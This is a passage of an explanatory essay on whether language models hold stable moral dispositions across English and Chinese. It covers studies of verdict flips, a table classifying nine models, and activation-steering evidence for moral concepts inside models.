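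The priorities also explain only part of the verdicts. When a model judged one story harshly and another leniently, the regression gives the harshly judged story a higher score about 77% of the time in English and 78% in Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Does Chinese bring in a different moral framework?

The paper contradicts itself. It states in its discussion that models do not adopt a different moral framework in Chinese, but claims in its conclusion that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts".

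The second claim depends on three stories that Li and colleagues selected because the verdict flipped and the moral scores changed a lot. In one, a woman discovered that her brother had a secret daughter and told their parents. The model condemned her in English for violating her brother's privacy, but excused her in Chinese because she acted out of concern for the truth and the family. The comparison is between a fully English condition and a fully Chinese one, so it can't show that the reasoning language was responsible. Three selected cases are also weak evidence against a pattern estimated from nearly 1,900 stories.

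In one story, the moderator of an online forum deleted every thread about a controversial public figure. The English verdict described this as censorship, while the Chinese one described it as maintaining order. The story's equality score went from −2 in English to +2 in Chinese. Stable rankings could miss this kind of change, because a model can give fairness the same weight in both languages and still reach different verdicts if it treats the deletion as unfair in one and even-handed in the other. Such large changes are unusual, since the scores for the English and Chinese versions had a correlation of 0.89 for the Reddit posts and 0.83 for the Chinese dilemmas.

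Five language models produced the scores, and three of them, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, also judged the stories. As a check, two of the paper's authors scored 20 stories in both languages, choosing many that were hard to score. Their agreement with the models had a kappa of 0.41 for care, 0.10 for loyalty and 0.00 for proportionality. The human and model scores were usually within one point of each other, but that is a lenient standard on a five-point scale.

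Systematic scoring errors could explain the stable rankings, because the same five models scored both versions of each story and may have made the same mistakes twice. Random errors would tend to scramble the order. If the errors were systematic, a model's priorities would still be stable, but what the paper calls loyalty might be something else. Either way, these priorities help to predict harshness, but a stable ranking of care and loyalty doesn't show whether a model would push the man off the footbridge.

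### Models whose pattern changed

Li and colleagues also classify the nine models by how often their verdicts flipped and by what made them flip. They measure the second by the ratio of reasoning-language flips to translation flips. They call a ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 balanced, and say that a model's pattern changed if its ratio was balanced for one set of dilemmas but not the other.

| Model | Highest flip rate | Ratio for Reddit posts | Ratio for Chinese dilemmas | Classification |
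|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17.4% | 1.13 | 0.86 | Coherent |
| Claude | 19.0% | 1.00 | 0.59 | Context-sensitive |
| Grok | 16.9% | 0.82 | 0.56 | Context-sensitive |
| GLM | 16.2% | 0.84 | 0.73 | Context-sensitive |
| Ernie | 36.5% | 1.15 | 1.08 | Unstable |
| Qwen | 23.4% | 0.92 | 1.00 | Unstable |
| Nemotron | 22.6% | 1.01 | 0.93 | Unstable |
| Magistral | 22.5% | 1.04 | 0.83 | Unstable |
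| GPT-OSS | 21.0% | 0.83 | 0.58 | Volatile |

The pattern changed in Claude, Grok, GLM and GPT-OSS, which seems to be evidence against a stable disposition, but much of this depends on where Li and colleagues set their thresholds, which they describe as illustrative. DeepSeek's ratio fell by 0.27, more than Grok's, GLM's or GPT-OSS's, yet DeepSeek is the only model they call coherent, because it stayed just inside the balanced range. GPT-OSS counts as volatile partly because its flip rate is exactly at the 21% cut-off, which is the median of the nine models, so about half of them had to count as high.

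The ratio fell in eight of the nine models, which suggests that the Chinese dilemmas, or their English translations, differed from the Reddit posts in a way that lowered it. A change in what makes verdicts flip also isn't a change in moral priorities, so the classification is only weak evidence against stable rankings.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Consistent answers don't always show a general moral disposition. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) took a published scenario about insider trading by an AI agent and varied seven kinds of surface detail, such as the company's name, the tools and the sentence structure, while keeping the decision and its trade-offs the same. These changes severely affected the verdicts of the four models that engaged with the scenario. The models that refused every time might have a robust disposition against insider trading, or their training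 might have taught them to recognise and refuse this well-known scenario. The same two explanations are possible for a model that always refuses to push the man off the footbridge.

Evidence from inside the models could help. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in 14 versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each moral foundation, they calculated a direction:

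v = average activation for scenarios about that foundation − average activation for other scenarios

They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. The results matched people's labels for the posts, so the models distinguished care from authority, for example, much as people do. This structure was present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions, although that training altered parts of it.

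To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added them to the model's activations while it was answering:

new activation = old activation + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Changing α shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways, so the directions influence what a model writes rather than merely correlating with moral text.

This is good evidence that models have usable moral concepts, which counts against the idea that each answer is an isolated reaction to wording. It is weaker evidence of a stable disposition. A person can understand purity without caring about it, and a model could have a clear concept of purity but weight it differently in each prompt.

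The study also doesn't settle whether languages share these concepts. Yu and colleagues chose models that differ in size, later training and whether the developer is Western or Chinese, but comparing Llama with Qwen doesn't test the effect of prompting in English or Chinese. Li and colleagues cite research on how models switch between languages in their late layers, but that research is about inconsistent answers to factual questions.

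Researchers could adapt the method by calculating the direction for care once from English scenarios and once from Hindi ones. If adding the English direction changed Hindi answers as much as adding the Hindi direction did, the model would probably be using the same concept of care in both languages. To study consequentialist lean, they would need a different direction, such as one that separates approving of harm for a better outcome from refusing to cause it.

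### Is a disposition that depends on language unstable?

A model's moral disposition can be stable even if its verdicts vary with language, just as sugar's solubility is stable even though it dissolves in water but not in oil. If a model gave harsh verdicts 55% of the time in English and 33% in Chinese, in every wording and on every date, its behaviour would be predictable, so it would have a stable disposition that depends partly on language. GPT-4o's fall from 30% to 14% on an identical prompt is a clearer case of instability.

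Moore and colleagues set a stricter standard. They assume that consistency is necessary for having a value at all, and expect a person fluent in several languages to answer a question similarly in each. On that view, a model that is strict in English and lenient in Chinese has no single value, even if its answers are predictable.

Some people would fail this standard too. In the first experiment by Costa and colleagues, the share of participants who would push the man was 13 percentage points higher in a foreign language. Each person answered in only one language, but languages were assigned at random, so the gap implies that at least about one in eight people would have answered differently in the other language.

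People's judgments also shift within one language. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave people ambiguous dilemmas in which one option broke a rule. They chose that option 57% of the time. Emphasising relationships raised the share by 12 percentage points, and emotional and consequentialist framings raised it by less. The differences between dilemmas (a standard deviation of 1.25) were more than twice as large as those between people (0.55). Adding a consequentialist framing had an effect of 0.44 on the same scale, nearly as large as a typical difference between people.

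However, a change in framing can add a moral reason. Many deontologists think that people owe more to a friend than to a stranger, so someone who changes their answer when the victim becomes a friend may be consistent. Translation normally adds no such reason. The woman who revealed her brother's secret did the same thing in English and in Chinese, and local customs could justify a different verdict only if the language is a clue to where she lives. A model that judges her differently in the two languages may therefore have a stable disposition without a consistent moral view.

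People who notice that their moral verdicts conflict can reconsider them. Researchers could have a model do the same by showing it both of its verdicts and asking for a final one, once in English and once in Chinese. If the final verdicts matched across many dilemmas and wordings, that would be some evidence of a single moral view behind the two original answers.
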